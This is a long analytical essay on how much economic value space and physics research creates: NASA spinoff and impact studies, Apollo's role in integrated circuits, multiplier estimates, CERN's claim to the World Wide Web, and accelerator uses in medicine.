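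The consulting firm Mathematica published one of these studies, *Quantifying the benefits to the national economy from secondary applications*, in the mid-1970s. It covers integrated circuits, gas turbines, insulation for very cold liquids and NASTRAN, a computer program that calculates how large structures behave under load. Mathematica estimated how much sooner industry had these technologies because of NASA's requirements, and credited NASA with the value of that head start rather than the technologies' full value. This is the right way to measure what NASA added. The estimate came to $7 billion over ten years, more than twice NASA's 1975 budget. But Mathematica chose four successful technologies, and the $7 billion does not subtract the cost of developing them, because nobody could separate that cost from the rest of NASA's spending.

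In 1977 a second firm, Mathtech, did compare benefits with costs for nine of the more successful products that had passed through NASA's technology transfer programme. The benefits were three times the costs for research on how trains and track interact, four times for the heart pacemaker, 41 times for a laser tool for cataract surgery and 340 times for zinc-rich coatings.

These ratios are so high partly because Mathtech counted only the cost of developing the products further and bringing them to market. It left out the cost of the original research, reasoning that NASA would have paid for that anyway. This is reasonable when deciding whether NASA should have a transfer office, and the ratios suggest that it should. But they don't help decide whether to fund the space programme, because that means paying for the original research too. The results were also partly forecasts, and Hertzfeld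 regretted that nobody had checked whether they came true.

The European Space Agency had economists from Strasbourg interview its main contractors. The economists reported in 1978 that contractors gained 2.7 times the value of their contracts through new technology, extra sales, better management and more skilled staff. Staff skills made up the largest share of the gains, at about 35%. Hertzfeld thought these results should be at least as accurate as the American national estimates, because the interviews covered more than 80% of the contractors. But contractors who wanted more contracts had some reason to overstate their gains, and the study did not count what their competitors lost. The Strasbourg team declined to call the ratio a full return on investment, though much of the later literature has done so.

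### What NASA's impact reports count

Since 2020 NASA has published economic impact reports, each covering a single year. The first found that in 2019 NASA's work generated $64.3 billion of economic activity, supported 312,000 jobs and contributed about $7 billion in taxes, according to Carreau, in *NASA Tallies Benefits To U.S. Economy*. The report came out during negotiations over a budget request that would have raised NASA's funding by 12%, according to *NASA efforts had a $65 billion economic impact last year*. For a later edition, a team at the University of Illinois Chicago estimated that NASA's work supported nearly 340,000 jobs, according to The Planetary Society (2022).

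The $64.3 billion is a count of the economic activity that follows when NASA spends money. Because it is about three times NASA's 2019 budget, readers may easily mistake it for a threefold return. If NASA pays $100 million for a rocket engine, the manufacturer might buy $40 million of parts, the parts maker might buy $10 million of metal, and the workers at all these firms might spend $50 million of their wages in shops. The total would be $200 million even if the engine exploded during testing. This total also counts the parts twice, once when the manufacturer buys them and again in the price of the engine.

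Such a total is not even a fiscal multiplier, the extra economic output produced by one extra dollar of public spending, because it does not deduct what the same engineers and factories would otherwise have produced. Hertzfeld had already set this kind of figure aside in the 1980s, because the short-term effects of space spending are much like those of any other government spending or a tax cut, and last only as long as the spending does.

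In the less famous half of the Chase study, Evans compared two versions of 1975, one of which had $1 billion more for NASA and $1 billion less for other federal programmes. Manufacturing had 20,000 more jobs in that version, but GNP after inflation was $820.7 billion in both.

Officials nevertheless present the activity count as a return. NASA's Jim Bridenstine said the first report confirmed that taxpayers' investment in space "yields tremendous returns", according to SpaceWatch.Global. Florida Media Now's *NASA* (2024) concludes that the agency "largely pays for itself". It does not literally do so, because $7 billion in taxes is only about a third of NASA's 2019 cost, and governments would have collected much of that tax anyway if Congress had spent NASA's budget on something else.

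## Apollo contracts, integrated circuits and the growth of manufacturing

The integrated circuit, or computer chip, is the best candidate for a large spillover from Apollo. The programme's engineers bought more early chips than anyone else, because their guidance computer had to fit into two cubic feet of the spacecraft. NASA's share of the credit for the value of chips depends on how much later they would have become cheap and reliable if the United States had not gone to the Moon.

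### Who invented the chip and who bought it

An integrated circuit combines several components, such as transistors and resistors, on one piece of semiconductor. Two engineers, neither of whom worked for NASA, usually share the credit for inventing it. Texas Instruments announced Jack Kilby's circuit in March 1959, but workers had to connect its parts by hand with gold wires. That July, Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor filed a patent on a chip with metal connections on its surface, which suited mass production. *Silicon Chips Take Man to the Moon* (Laws, 2019), a history by a museum curator who once worked at Fairchild, dates the company's first commercial chip to March 1961, two months before President Kennedy proposed the Moon landing.

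The armed forces influenced the technology before NASA did. Noyce's design depended on the planar process, his colleague Jean Hoerni's method of protecting the silicon with a layer of oxide. According to the Computer History Museum (2017), Hoerni invented it in response to a possible reliability problem in the guidance computer of the Minuteman I nuclear missile. The Navy bought 64 of Kilby's circuits, at $1,000 each, to try out for its Polaris missile, but they arrived too late to use.

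NASA's part began in 1962, when the Instrumentation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which was designing the Apollo guidance computer, bought 100 Fairchild chips at $43.50 each. The laboratory then persuaded NASA to let it build the computer from these chips. Each computer needed about 4,000 of them. According to Laws, the project consumed 60% of American chip production in 1963. A NASA history page gives the figure as 60% of all the chips then available in the world.

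The Air Force was another major early customer, buying chips for its Minuteman II missile. Laws doesn't mention Minuteman, so a reader of that history could easily suppose that NASA was almost the only buyer. If Apollo took 60% of American production in 1963, Minuteman took at most 40%, and probably less, because other aerospace projects were buying chips too. The Computer History Museum's *1962* describes the Apollo computer as the largest user of chips through 1965.

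### What the orders changed

The price of an integrated circuit fell from $1,000 to an average of $20–30 within a few years. This comparison overstates the drop, because the $1,000 circuits were handmade samples from a different company. The price of Fairchild's own chips fell from $43.50 to $20–30, a drop of between a third and a half.

Apollo's clearest contribution may have been to manufacturing. Fairchild's yield, the share of its chips that worked, was high enough for a modest product launch but far too low for Apollo's orders. Ed Porter, a technician, suggested a newer way of growing layers of silicon on the wafer, called epitaxy, which raised the yield more than 25-fold. Without such a large customer, Fairchild would have had less reason to solve the problem so soon. But engineers had already developed epitaxy for transistors, so other chip makers could have adopted it too.

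NASA also made the chips more trustworthy. Rival computer companies had objected that nobody had proved the new chips reliable, so NASA required extensive tests and inspections of the suppliers' factories. MIT built the computer's logic from a single type of chip so that it could test that type in very large numbers. Laws reports no failures in fourteen missions, and believes that Apollo's commitment to chips gave them credibility with other buyers.

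Those buyers' demand for chips soon far exceeded NASA's. The two generations of Apollo computer used about a million chips. By the mid-1960s the commercial computer maker Burroughs was planning to buy 20 million from Fairchild for a single series of machines. The leading chip makers were so busy that they lost interest in Apollo's exacting orders, and Philco, a Ford subsidiary that wanted to get back into the chip business, made most of the later Apollo chips.

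Given the missile orders and how quickly commercial demand appeared, NASA probably brought forward cheap, reliable chips by a year or two. Under the timing formula with a 3% discount rate, NASA's share of their value is then 3–6%. That share alone could have repaid the space programme. If the chip's entire future had been worth $1 trillion in the 1960s, bringing it forward by one year would have been worth $29 billion, about what NASA spent from 1959 to 1969.

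However, that holds only if today's chips would also be arriving a year or two late. The industry would more likely have caught up. An order for 20 million chips gives manufacturers far more practice than an order for a million, and Burroughs would have wanted faster computers even without Apollo. If the industry did catch up, NASA deserves credit only for gains during a few years in the 1960s, when chips were scarce and did little for the economy as a whole.

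### Using Soviet rockets to study American factories

Judging whether Apollo made the economy more productive requires evidence from more than one technology. *Moonshot*, published by the economists Shawn Kantor and Alexander Whalley in the *American Economic Review* in September 2025, looked for a broader effect in American manufacturing. It used 6,759 observations, each covering one industry in one urban county in one census year between 1947 and 1992, whereas the Chase study of the 1970s relied on fifteen yearly totals for the whole country.

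The main difficulty in measuring NASA's effect on local growth is that NASA chose its contractors for their competence. It may have "harvested" technology that was already promising, in places that were about to grow anyway. A simple comparison of places that got NASA money with places that didn't would count that growth as an effect of NASA's spending.

To deal with this problem, Kantor and Whalley (2023) began, in the working-paper version, with declassified CIA reports on the Soviet space programme. Soviet engineers faced the same physics as NASA's, but they had no reason to favour technologies in which American firms happened to lead. The reports therefore show which technologies spaceflight requires, regardless of which American companies seemed likely to succeed.

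Next they searched American patents from before 1958 for the technologies in the reports. They counted how often a set of scientific terms, such as "satellites" and "propellant", appeared in each document, and treated the counts for a report and a patent as two lists of numbers, a and b. The similarity of the two documents was:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b means multiplying the matching counts and adding up the results, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the two lists when treated as arrows in space. If a report uses two terms three and four times, and a patent uses them six and eight times, the similarity is 1, because the proportions are identical. If the documents have no terms in common, it is 0. Kantor and Whalley combined the scores of all the patents from each industry in a county, such as electronics, to measure how well prepared that industry was for space work before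 NASA existed. They labelled the industries that scored above the median "high space capability".

Finally, they compared growth in three ways at once: before and after 1958, in places with high and low scores, and in space industries and other industries. They counted electronics and transportation equipment (which includes aircraft and spacecraft) as the space industries because these received nearly 90% of NASA's spending on manufacturing contractors. The table uses invented growth rates to show how the comparison works.

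| | Growth where the score was high | Growth where the score was low | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space industries | 60% | 20% | 40 points |
| Other industries | 15% | 10% | 5 points |

In this example, the estimated effect of the space race is 40 − 5 = 35 percentage points. Subtracting the figure for low-scoring places removes the effect of any nationwide boom in electronics and aircraft manufacturing. Subtracting the figure for other industries removes the effect of anything that helped high-scoring places in general, such as a better-educated workforce.

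Before 1958 the favoured industries grew at about the same rate as the others, as the method requires. Military contracts are a more serious concern, because a county that was good at missiles in 1957 might have attracted those too. The estimates barely changed when Kantor and Whalley accounted for military spending, military patents and defence-funded scientists, although they concede that their data probably miss many of the military patents.

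### Bigger firms, but no more productive

In the American Economic Association's interview *Technological spillovers* (2025), Kantor says that employment, capital and value added in the favoured industries grew by 35 to 50% relative to the comparison group. Value added is the value of a firm's output minus the cost of the materials and parts it bought. There was no similar growth in other industries in the same counties, or in neighbouring counties.

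Productivity did not rise detectably, even in the space industries. A firm that increases its workers, machinery and output by 40% is larger, but it produces no more per worker or machine. If Apollo's engineers had made discoveries that other nearby manufacturers could use, output should have grown faster than labour and capital. The effects were also not much larger in the late 1980s than in the 1960s, which counts against the idea that the benefits were just delayed.

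Kantor and Whalley also estimated the fiscal multiplier of NASA's contracts. If NASA buys a $1 million spacecraft and the multiplier is 1, total output rises by $1 million, so the economy has made the spacecraft without giving up anything else. A multiplier above 1 means that the purchase also led to further production. If the multiplier is below 1, the purchase displaced some other work, perhaps because engineers who would have designed airliners worked on the spacecraft instead.

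Their estimate of the multiplier was about 0.3, which is low by either of two comparisons. Florida State University, where Kantor teaches, compares it with 0.6 to 0.8 for government spending in general, and the 2023 working paper cited a survey that put local multipliers at 1.8.

The multiplier is small, even though firms grew by a third or more, because NASA's contracts were very large compared with the industries that received them. In the 2023 data, the average industry in a county had value added of $72 million in 1958, so growth of 35% would add about $25 million. NASA spent roughly $80 million more in the favoured places, and $25 million divided by $80 million gives a multiplier of about 0.3. This is only a rough check, since value added rose after 1958.

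### Why the multiplier fell from 1.6 to 0.3

Readers may also find a multiplier of 1.6, which comes from the July 2023 version of this research, but the published estimate should replace it. The abstract was also revised, from "meaningful economic effects" to "only modest" ones.

The interview about the published paper gives the new figure but doesn't explain why it is lower than the old one. The 2023 method suggests part of the reason. Kantor and Whalley had scaled up their estimate from value added to total output, which includes the cost of parts and materials bought from suppliers. Total output in American manufacturing was then roughly twice value added, so dropping this step would cut 1.6 to about 0.8, which doesn't account for the whole fall.

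The 2023 version also used the value-added results to estimate a social rate of return of 77% a year. That figure is unlikely to still be right after a fivefold cut in the multiplier, and people should stop quoting it unless somebody recalculates it.

### What a comparison of counties cannot see

Kantor and Whalley acknowledge that their study leaves out NASA's spending at universities and its own research centres, benefits in foreign countries, and anything outside manufacturing. Private contractors employed about 90% of the people working on NASA's programmes in 1965, so the study covers most of the effort. But the universities and NASA's centres may have done more of the basic research, which others are more likely to be able to use.

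Comparing places with high and low scores could miss much of the benefit of Apollo's chip orders. MIT designed the Apollo computer in Massachusetts, Raytheon built it there, and Fairchild made most of the early chips in California. But if Apollo's orders made chips cheaper for every computer company in the country, places with low scores gained too, and subtracting one group's gains from the other's cancels out that shared benefit. The effect of engineers who trained on Apollo and later took their skills elsewhere would be just as hard to detect.

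Falling prices cause another problem, because Kantor and Whalley measured productivity from firms' revenue. If a chip maker halves its price and sells the same number of chips, its revenue halves and it appears less productive, although its customers are better off. The study is good evidence against large productivity gains among the contractors and their neighbours, but much weaker evidence against a benefit that spread across the country through better and cheaper components.

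### Following the patents

Patent citations can show knowledge spreading beyond neighbouring counties. A patent must list relevant earlier inventions, so a company that cites a NASA patent may have learnt something from NASA. Jaffe, Fogarty and Banks (1997), in *Evidence from Patents and Patent Citations on the Impact of NASA*, found a "golden age" of NASA patents in the second half of the 1970s but could not explain it. The spillovers were concentrated in a few places with both federal laboratories and companies, including California, Texas, Ohio and Alabama.

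Citations are a noisy measure of spillovers. A case study of one branch of NASA's Lewis Research Center, where Banks worked, found that about two-thirds of the citations reflected a real spillover after spurious ones were excluded. Even a citation that reflects a real spillover doesn't show how much the knowledge was worth, or whether the company would soon have found it elsewhere.

Corrado, Grassi and Paolillo (2025), in *Technology Spillovers from the Final Frontier*, used citations to reach a much more favourable estimate than Kantor and Whalley's. They analysed 7.5 million American patents with PageRank, the method that Google's founders devised for ranking web pages. A patent scores highly if it cites space patents, or if it cites other patents that do. The scores then went into a mathematical model of the American economy, which produced these multipliers, with later gains discounted:

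| Years after the spending | Conditions of 1960 | Conditions of 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 25 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 50 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 2.2 | 1.6 |

Without discounting, the 1960 multiplier reaches 6.0 after a century. The multipliers for 2011 are lower because space activity was by then producing far fewer new technologies relative to its size.

The two studies differ less on spinoffs than they appear to from these numbers. Corrado and colleagues attribute the 1.1 after five years mainly to the ordinary effects of extra spending. New technology adds only about 0.3 over the first 25 years, and most of its benefit comes later. Kantor and Whalley's data end in 1992, too early to test such a slow effect.

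There are also reasons to doubt the larger figures. The model's "space sector" is the whole aerospace manufacturing industry, including makers of ordinary aircraft. Corrado and colleagues used patent citations to assume that 7.6% of other industries' new technology starts in aerospace, and the long-run multipliers depend on that assumption. The model doesn't test whether citations represent real borrowing. One of the most influential patents by their measure, from 1973, describes a system for sending solar power down from space. Later inventors cited it widely, but nobody built such a power station in the decades that followed.

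### Other federal research seems to have done better

Studies of government research as a whole tend to find larger spillovers than Kantor and Whalley did. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, examined what followed large changes in the research budgets of five federal agencies. According to Clancy's summary, a 1% increase in accumulated federal research tends to raise national productivity by 0.2% after 8 to 15 years, with a stronger effect for civilian research than for defence. Dyèvre (2024), in *Public R&D Spillovers and Productivity Growth*, used changes in funding caused by events such as wars and the space race, and found that public research has at least twice the spillovers of private research.

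Apollo may have done worse than this average because of the kind of work it paid for. Kantor argues in the American Economic Association interview that the programme "cobbled together ideas that were already existing" and sped up their development, without adding much fundamental knowledge. Fairchild's chip fits that description well. *The Public Origins of American Innovation* (Gazzani, Martinez and colleagues, 2025) finds the strongest links to later productivity growth in work funded by the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation, which support medical and basic research. It also finds that universities and research institutes turn public money into wider economic gains more effectively than profit-making firms. Universities accounted for only 1.7% of the people working on NASA's programmes in 1965. If Apollo followed the same pattern, the small share of its money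 that went to universities may have produced larger spillovers per dollar than the contracts Kantor and Whalley studied.

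## The World Wide Web and how much credit CERN deserves for it

CERN does the kind of basic research that seems to produce larger spillovers than Apollo's contracts did. Its most famous by-product is the World Wide Web, the system of linked pages that people read over the internet. Tim Berners-Lee, a software engineer, invented the Web while working at CERN, so CERN has a far better claim to it than NASA has to Velcro or Teflon. It is much less clear how much later something similar would have appeared without CERN, and whether it would have been free to use.

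### How the Web began

CERN kept losing information in the 1980s. People typically stayed for two years and took much of their knowledge of the equipment with them. Berners-Lee wrote in *Information Management* (1989) that people had often recorded the missing details but nobody could find them. The laboratory's computers were also incompatible, so a physicist who found a colleague's name in one system might need a different program on a different machine to look up his email address.

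Berners-Lee's solution was hypertext, which is text with links that lead the reader to other text. He had already written a small hypertext program during a short contract at CERN in 1980, and in March 1989 he proposed a system that would link documents across the laboratory's different computers. His boss, Mike Sendall, wrote "Vague but exciting" on the proposal, according to CERN's archive. Little happened until September 1990, when Sendall let him buy a computer made by NeXT and start programming. By Christmas he had a working version, as W3C's *A Little History of the World Wide Web* records. (W3C is the organisation that sets the Web's technical standards.)

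The system has three parts. Every page has an address, now called a URL, which names the computer that holds the page and the page's location on it. A transfer protocol, HTTP, sets the rules for requesting a page and sending it back. A markup language, HTML, uses labels in the text to mark headings and links. When a reader selects a link, the browser (the program that displays pages) reads the link's address, uses HTTP to request the page from that computer, and displays it.

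This got round the problem of incompatible computers because the machines only had to follow the same rules. Berners-Lee and Cailliau explained in *WorldWideWeb* (1990) that a browser could highlight links for people with a mouse and number them for people with a simple text terminal, who would type the number of the link they wanted. Robert Cailliau, a longtime CERN programmer, had helped rewrite the proposal so that managers could understand it.

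Berners-Lee offered the software to the public on 6 August 1991. In his announcement, quoted in Cybercultural's *1991*, he wrote that the project had begun as a way for physicists to share data, news and documentation. Physicists were also among the first to adopt it. In December 1991, the SLAC laboratory in California installed the first Web server (a computer or program that supplies pages on request) outside Europe, to give access to a database of physics papers, according to SLAC's *Early Web Chronology and Documents (1991-1994)*. By January 1993, there were about 50 Web servers.

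### What CERN supplied and what it didn't

Particle physics gave Berners-Lee a severe version of the problem and a community eager for a solution. CERN's experiments brought together teams from many countries, which used their own computers and still needed each other's documents after returning home. Sendall's tolerance also mattered, because a stricter manager could reasonably have rejected a vague proposal unrelated to building an accelerator.

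CERN also had an internet connection by the time the Web was proposed, but only just. Ben Segal, who coordinated the introduction of the internet's protocols at the laboratory, recalls in *Internet prehistory at CERN* that CERN restricted them to its own site until January 1989, when it opened its first external links. That was two months before the proposal. Segal believes the Web could have come considerably earlier if CERN had connected sooner. If he is right, CERN's networking policy delayed the Web, even though its working conditions encouraged it.

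Much of what the Web built on came from outside CERN. The internet grew out of a network that the US Defense Department's research agency had funded since the 1960s. The engineer Vannevar Bush described a machine for following links between documents in 1945, and Ted Nelson coined the word "hypertext" in the 1960s. Tim Berners-Lee developed the Web on a computer made by NeXT, Steve Jobs's company. Mosaic, the browser that made the Web popular in 1993, came from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois.

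Berners-Lee and Cailliau proposed the Web as an office system, not as part of any physics experiment, although they planned to study the information needs of one experiment's members. They asked for five staff and about 80,000, presumably in Swiss francs, for equipment and software. An airline or a bank with incompatible computers and high staff turnover might have wanted much the same thing. Berners-Lee made a similar point in 1989, calling CERN "a model in miniature of the rest of world in a few years time". CERN therefore had a good reason to act first, but the comparison also implies that others would soon have had the same reason.

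In December 1994, CERN's member states approved the Large Hadron Collider on a tight budget. W3C reports that CERN therefore stopped developing the Web and handed the work to a French computing institute. Berners-Lee had already left for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

### Gopher and other rivals

Gopher is the strongest evidence that something like the Web was near. Programmers at the University of Minnesota wrote it in about three weeks and released it in April 1991, four months before Berners-Lee announced the Web's software. Users chose items from menus, which could lead to files or further menus on any Gopher server in the world. The main difference from the Web was that Gopher kept its links in menus rather than inside documents. Lee argues in *Where Have all the Gophers Gone?* that these menu links made Gopher a form of hypertext too.

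Gopher was well ahead of the Web at first. In March 1992 the two teams presented their systems at an internet engineering meeting in San Diego, and Berners-Lee suggested combining them. According to MinnPost's *The rise and fall of the Gopher protocol* (2016), Mark McCahill of the Gopher team looked at the Web, which had no pictures and ran mainly on NeXT computers, and declined. Gopher still had 6,958 known servers in April 1994, while the Web had just over 1,500 that June.

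Other systems were further from what the Web became. WAIS searched the text of documents across the internet but didn't link them together. Apple and Xerox had hypertext programs, and Cailliau had been considering Apple's HyperCard for CERN's documentation, according to Hoffmann's *Vague, But Exciting*. Berners-Lee found in 1989 that most hypertext systems kept everything in a single database. He also noted that a recent workshop on hypertext standards had concentrated on exchanging documents on media such as optical discs, not over networks. He was trying to win support for his own project, but if his account is fair, the hypertext specialists were not about to build the Web.

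Nelson had wanted a worldwide system since the 1960s. His design, Xanadu, had links that worked in both directions and a way to pay authors for quotations, which made it much harder to build. The Web left these features out, so its links break whenever somebody moves a page. Gopher's developers considered Hyper-G, a more advanced system from Austria, better than either Gopher or the Web, but it never caught on.

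Without the Web, many people might have gone online through companies' own services, where the owner decides who can publish and on what terms. CompuServe, AOL and France's Minitel already sold online information, and most such services resisted the internet, according to the Computer History Museum's *Why Did the Web Win?*. Microsoft built a private network into Windows 95, then changed course because the Web was growing so quickly.

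### Gopher's fee and CERN's price list

In early 1993 the University of Minnesota announced that it would charge for some uses of Gopher. The reaction was furious. In a message titled *FYI*, Franks (1993), a mathematician who had hoped to see scholarly journals on Gopher, complained that journals could not afford to pay 7.5% of their gross receipts plus $5,000 a year. He expected the Web to benefit.

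The fee applied in fewer cases than many people thought. The University of Minnesota's licence let anyone use the software free for non-commercial purposes. McCahill (1993), in *article in september 20th issue of INFOWORLD*, explained that commercial sites needed a licence only for the university's own server software, and that other versions were freely available. But uncertainty about the licence put some people off. In Meshed Insights' *WWW*, a former IBM employee recalls that his team chose the Web partly because it worried that running a Gopher server might require a licence.

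The damage the fee did to Gopher is hard to separate from the effect of Mosaic, which appeared at almost the same time. Gopher's traffic still grew by 997% in 1993, while the Web's grew by 341,634% from a tiny base. The Web overtook Gopher in the spring of 1994. Lee cautions that traffic figures favour the Web, because a page with pictures involves more data than a menu. He thinks the fee did most harm by driving away outside programmers, who could have given Gopher the features the Web was gaining.

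CERN came close to making a similar mistake. Berners-Lee and Cailliau (1993), in *World-Wide Web distribution conditions*, asked their managers to authorise a draft dated 22 January that included a price list. The Macintosh browser would have cost 50 ECU (European Currency Units, the predecessor of the euro), and its source code 50,000 ECU. A company with up to 500 users could have paid 25,000 ECU to use the Web internally. Particle physicists everywhere, and academics in CERN's member states, would have paid nothing.

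The draft did make the most important parts free, namely a basic server, a simple text browser and the library of code that other programs relied on. But it put them under GNU licences, which require people who distribute modified versions to share their source code. On 30 April, two CERN directors signed a statement that gave up all rights to the same three components, so anyone could build a closed-source browser from them and sell it. CERN had feared that large companies would ignore the Web if its licence carried any legal risk, according to iRights.info's *The World Wide Web*.

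Berners-Lee now says the Web had to be free to succeed, and that he persuaded his managers to donate it. His 1990 proposal also promised free software, so he was probably sincere, but the price list shows that a free release was still not assured three months before it happened. CERN Courier's *CERN's ultimate act of openness* (2019) traces the release to CERN's legal duty to publish its results, but the same duty applied in January, when the draft included fees. The anger at Minnesota came between the draft and the release and may well have strengthened the case for charging nothing.

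The growth figures don't clearly show the immediate effect that CERN says the release had on the Web's spread. Visits to CERN's first server rose tenfold between August 1991 and August 1992, and tenfold again by August 1993. By Lee's figures, the Web had 0.002% of traffic on the main American internet network in January 1993. W3C puts it at 0.1% in March and 1% in September. The share seems to have grown faster before the release than after it, probably because of Mosaic, though these figures may not be strictly comparable. The release may have mattered more later, by assuring companies that CERN would never do what Minnesota had done.

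### How near was the alternative?

Brian Carpenter, who worked at CERN at the time, thinks somebody else would soon have written a browser like Mosaic, because suitable computers were spreading quickly through universities (Carpenter, 2016, *The Rise and Fall of the Gopher Protocol*). Students in Helsinki and Berkeley had released graphical browsers in 1992. This is good evidence that the Web didn't depend on Mosaic. It doesn't show that the world could have done without the Web itself, because those browsers displayed Berners-Lee's pages.

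Gopher is better evidence on that point, because its developers worked independently of CERN. They could have added pictures, full-text search and better menus, and Lee asks what Gopher might have become if it had received all the effort that went into the Web. Berners-Lee wrote in 1989 that there might be "many commercial solutions" within ten years. His forecast suggests a generous upper limit of ten years for the delay, though Gopher makes one to three years seem more likely.

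It is less certain that an open system would have emerged. The successful alternatives in 1993 were Gopher, whose owner had started charging, and commercial services. Meshed Insights argues that a patented Web would have gone nowhere, and Minnesota's experience with Gopher makes that believable. But it also shows how much programmers wanted a free system. Franks expected somebody to write free replacements for Gopher's servers, and free versions did exist by September. So an open system would probably have emerged eventually, though perhaps only after several incompatible ones had competed.

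### Applying the timing formula

The table applies the timing formula with a 3% discount rate and assumes, for illustration, that the Web's benefits had a present value of 1 trillion Swiss francs. The last column compares the credit with the 1.23 billion francs that CERN's member states owe for 2026. This comparison ignores inflation and the dates of past contributions.

| Years brought forward | Share of value credited | Credit, in billions of francs | Equivalent years of contributions |
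|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9% | 29 | 24 |
| 3 | 8.5% | 85 | 69 |
| 10 | 25.6% | 256 | 208 |

If the Web is worth the assumed trillion francs and CERN brought it forward by three years, this one spinoff would be worth roughly as much as all the member states' contributions since the 1950s, counted at today's rate. A one-year advance would be worth about a third as much. If the Web is worth 100 billion francs, a three-year advance would be worth only seven years of contributions.

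The formula assumes that the later system would have been just as good, which is exactly what people dispute about the Web. Suppose that the alternative would have come k years later and been worth a fraction q of what the Web is worth. Then the credit becomes:

credit = PV × (1 − q × (1 + r)^−k)

If the alternative had arrived three years later and been worth 90% as much as the Web, perhaps because its owner charged fees, CERN's credit would rise from 8.5% to 17.6%. Permanently losing a tenth of the value matters more than the three-year delay. But if the alternative had been 10% better than the Web, as admirers of Xanadu or Hyper-G might expect, the credit would be slightly below zero. Nobody can estimate the alternative's relative value (q) to within 10%, so no precise figure for CERN's credit deserves much confidence.

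### Credit for the laboratory or for the gift

Crediting CERN as a whole for the Web means imagining a world without the laboratory, in which Berners-Lee might have built his system for another employer or never have met the problem. A government deciding how much to spend on accelerators faces a different choice, because a CERN with a somewhat smaller collider would still have had visiting scientists, incompatible computers and Mike Sendall. The Web therefore gives little support to additional spending on accelerators, even if it would justify having founded CERN.

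The value of CERN's decision to give the Web away depends on what would have happened if CERN had charged for it. If the alternative was a private network, the decision could account for much of the Web's value, yet it cost CERN almost nothing. iRights.info reports that managers had earlier considered charging 100 to 200 francs per package but concluded that the fees would not even cover the cost of collecting them. If most of the credit belongs to the release, the Web is an excellent argument for giving away publicly funded software but a much weaker one for building colliders, since a hospital or a weather service can give away its software too.

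Adding the credit for inventing the Web to the credit for giving it away would be double counting. CERN could give the Web away only because it had been invented there, and the invention might have faded, as Gopher did, if CERN had not made it free.

### What one success says about the next laboratory

Even if CERN deserves full credit for the Web, its record does not justify expecting the next laboratory to produce something comparable. CERN has had one by-product of this size in about 70 years. If such successes arrive at random and at a steady rate, a standard 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about one every 13 years to one every 2,800 years, a more than 200-fold difference. At the higher rate, CERN would on average have produced between five and six by now, with only a 2.5% chance of producing one or none. At the lower rate, it would have had only a 2.5% chance of producing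 any.

Even this interval is too favourable to CERN, because the Web is part of the reason people ask about CERN's record. If 100 laboratories each had a 1% chance of producing something as valuable as the Web, the chance that at least one would succeed is 63%. Supporters of the successful laboratory would then cite its success as typical of such laboratories, though its chance had been only 1%. SLAC in California, Fermilab near Chicago and DESY in Hamburg also had visiting physicists and piles of documents. They were quick to install Web servers but didn't invent the Web, and a fair estimate has to include them.

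Averages from small samples don't help much either when one success is so much larger than the rest. Suppose that 99 laboratories each produce by-products worth 1 billion francs and the hundredth produces 1 trillion. The true average is about 11 billion. Somebody who samples ten at random has a 90% chance of missing the exception and reporting an average of 1 billion, and a 10% chance of including it and reporting about 101 billion.

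An estimate of the spinoffs from a new collider would be more reliable if it left out the Web and relied on smaller by-products, which are common enough to count and compare. Some of the conditions that led to the Web no longer exist, partly because the Web solved the problem of sharing documents between different computers. Others, such as international teams and managers who tolerate side projects, may well lead to something useful again, but forecasters can't tell from them how much it would be worth.

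## Accelerator and detector technology in medicine and industry

Particle physicists' equipment has led to many by-products smaller than the Web, and the most valuable are probably in hospitals. An accelerator uses electric fields to speed up charged particles, such as electrons or protons, and usually magnets to steer them. A detector turns a particle's passage into a recordable signal, such as a flash of light or a pulse of current. Physicists use accelerators to make particles collide and detectors to study what comes out. Doctors can use an accelerated beam to destroy a tumour, and detectors to image the inside of the body.

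### Radar and the hospital linac

Most radiotherapy patients receive X-rays from a linear accelerator, or linac. Microwaves push electrons down a straight tube into a metal target, which gives off the X-rays.

The microwave sources that power medical linear accelerators (linacs) came out of work on radar and aircraft navigation. The brothers Russell and Sigurd Varian invented the klystron, a tube that amplifies microwaves, at Stanford University in 1937. In 1940 John Randall and Harry Boot at the University of Birmingham built a magnetron, another microwave source, that was small and powerful enough for aircraft radar. Governments spent heavily on such tubes during the Second World War, and physicists in Britain and at Stanford then used them to accelerate electrons. Doctors at Hammersmith Hospital in London treated their first linac patient in 1953, and Stanford's doctors followed in 1956.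 Beam Line (1993), a magazine published by the SLAC laboratory, reported that doctors were using linacs to treat millions of cancer patients a year. Hospitals now have more than 10,000 linacs.

Physicists designed the linac's accelerating tube, but military funding had already made its microwave source practical. From 1951, hospitals could instead treat deep tumours with gamma rays from radioactive cobalt, so physics deserves credit for the linac's advantages over cobalt rather than for every patient a linac has cured.

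### Protons and carbon ions

X-rays damage tissue all the way through the body, whereas a proton does most of its damage just before it stops. Doctors can set that depth by choosing the proton's energy, which spares much of the healthy tissue behind a tumour. Robert Wilson, later the first director of the American particle physics laboratory Fermilab, proposed treating cancer this way in 1946. Doctors at Berkeley began in 1954, using an accelerator built for research. More than 300,000 people have since been treated with protons or heavier particles.

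CERN became involved much later. From 1996 to 2000 it worked with Austrian, Czech and Italian partners on a design for a medical accelerator that could also deliver carbon ions, which are heavier than protons and can kill some tumours that resist X-rays. The design led to two centres, CNAO in Italy and MedAustron in Austria. Rosemberg and colleagues report that these have treated nearly 9,000 patients since they opened in 2011 and 2016. That is at most 3% of the world total, although many had rare cancers that are hard to treat. Doctors in Chiba, Japan, were already treating patients with carbon ions in 1994, so CERN's contribution was to bring the therapy to more of Europe, probably sooner than otherwise.

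### PET scanners and their crystals

Positron emission tomography (PET) shows where the body is using a particular substance, often sugar, which tumours tend to consume quickly. Staff inject a form of the substance containing radioactive atoms that emit positrons, the antimatter counterparts of electrons. When a positron meets an electron, both disappear and produce two gamma rays that travel in opposite directions. A ring of crystals around the patient turns the gamma rays into flashes of light. If two crystals flash at almost the same moment, the atom was somewhere on the line between them. A computer builds the picture from a very large number of these lines.

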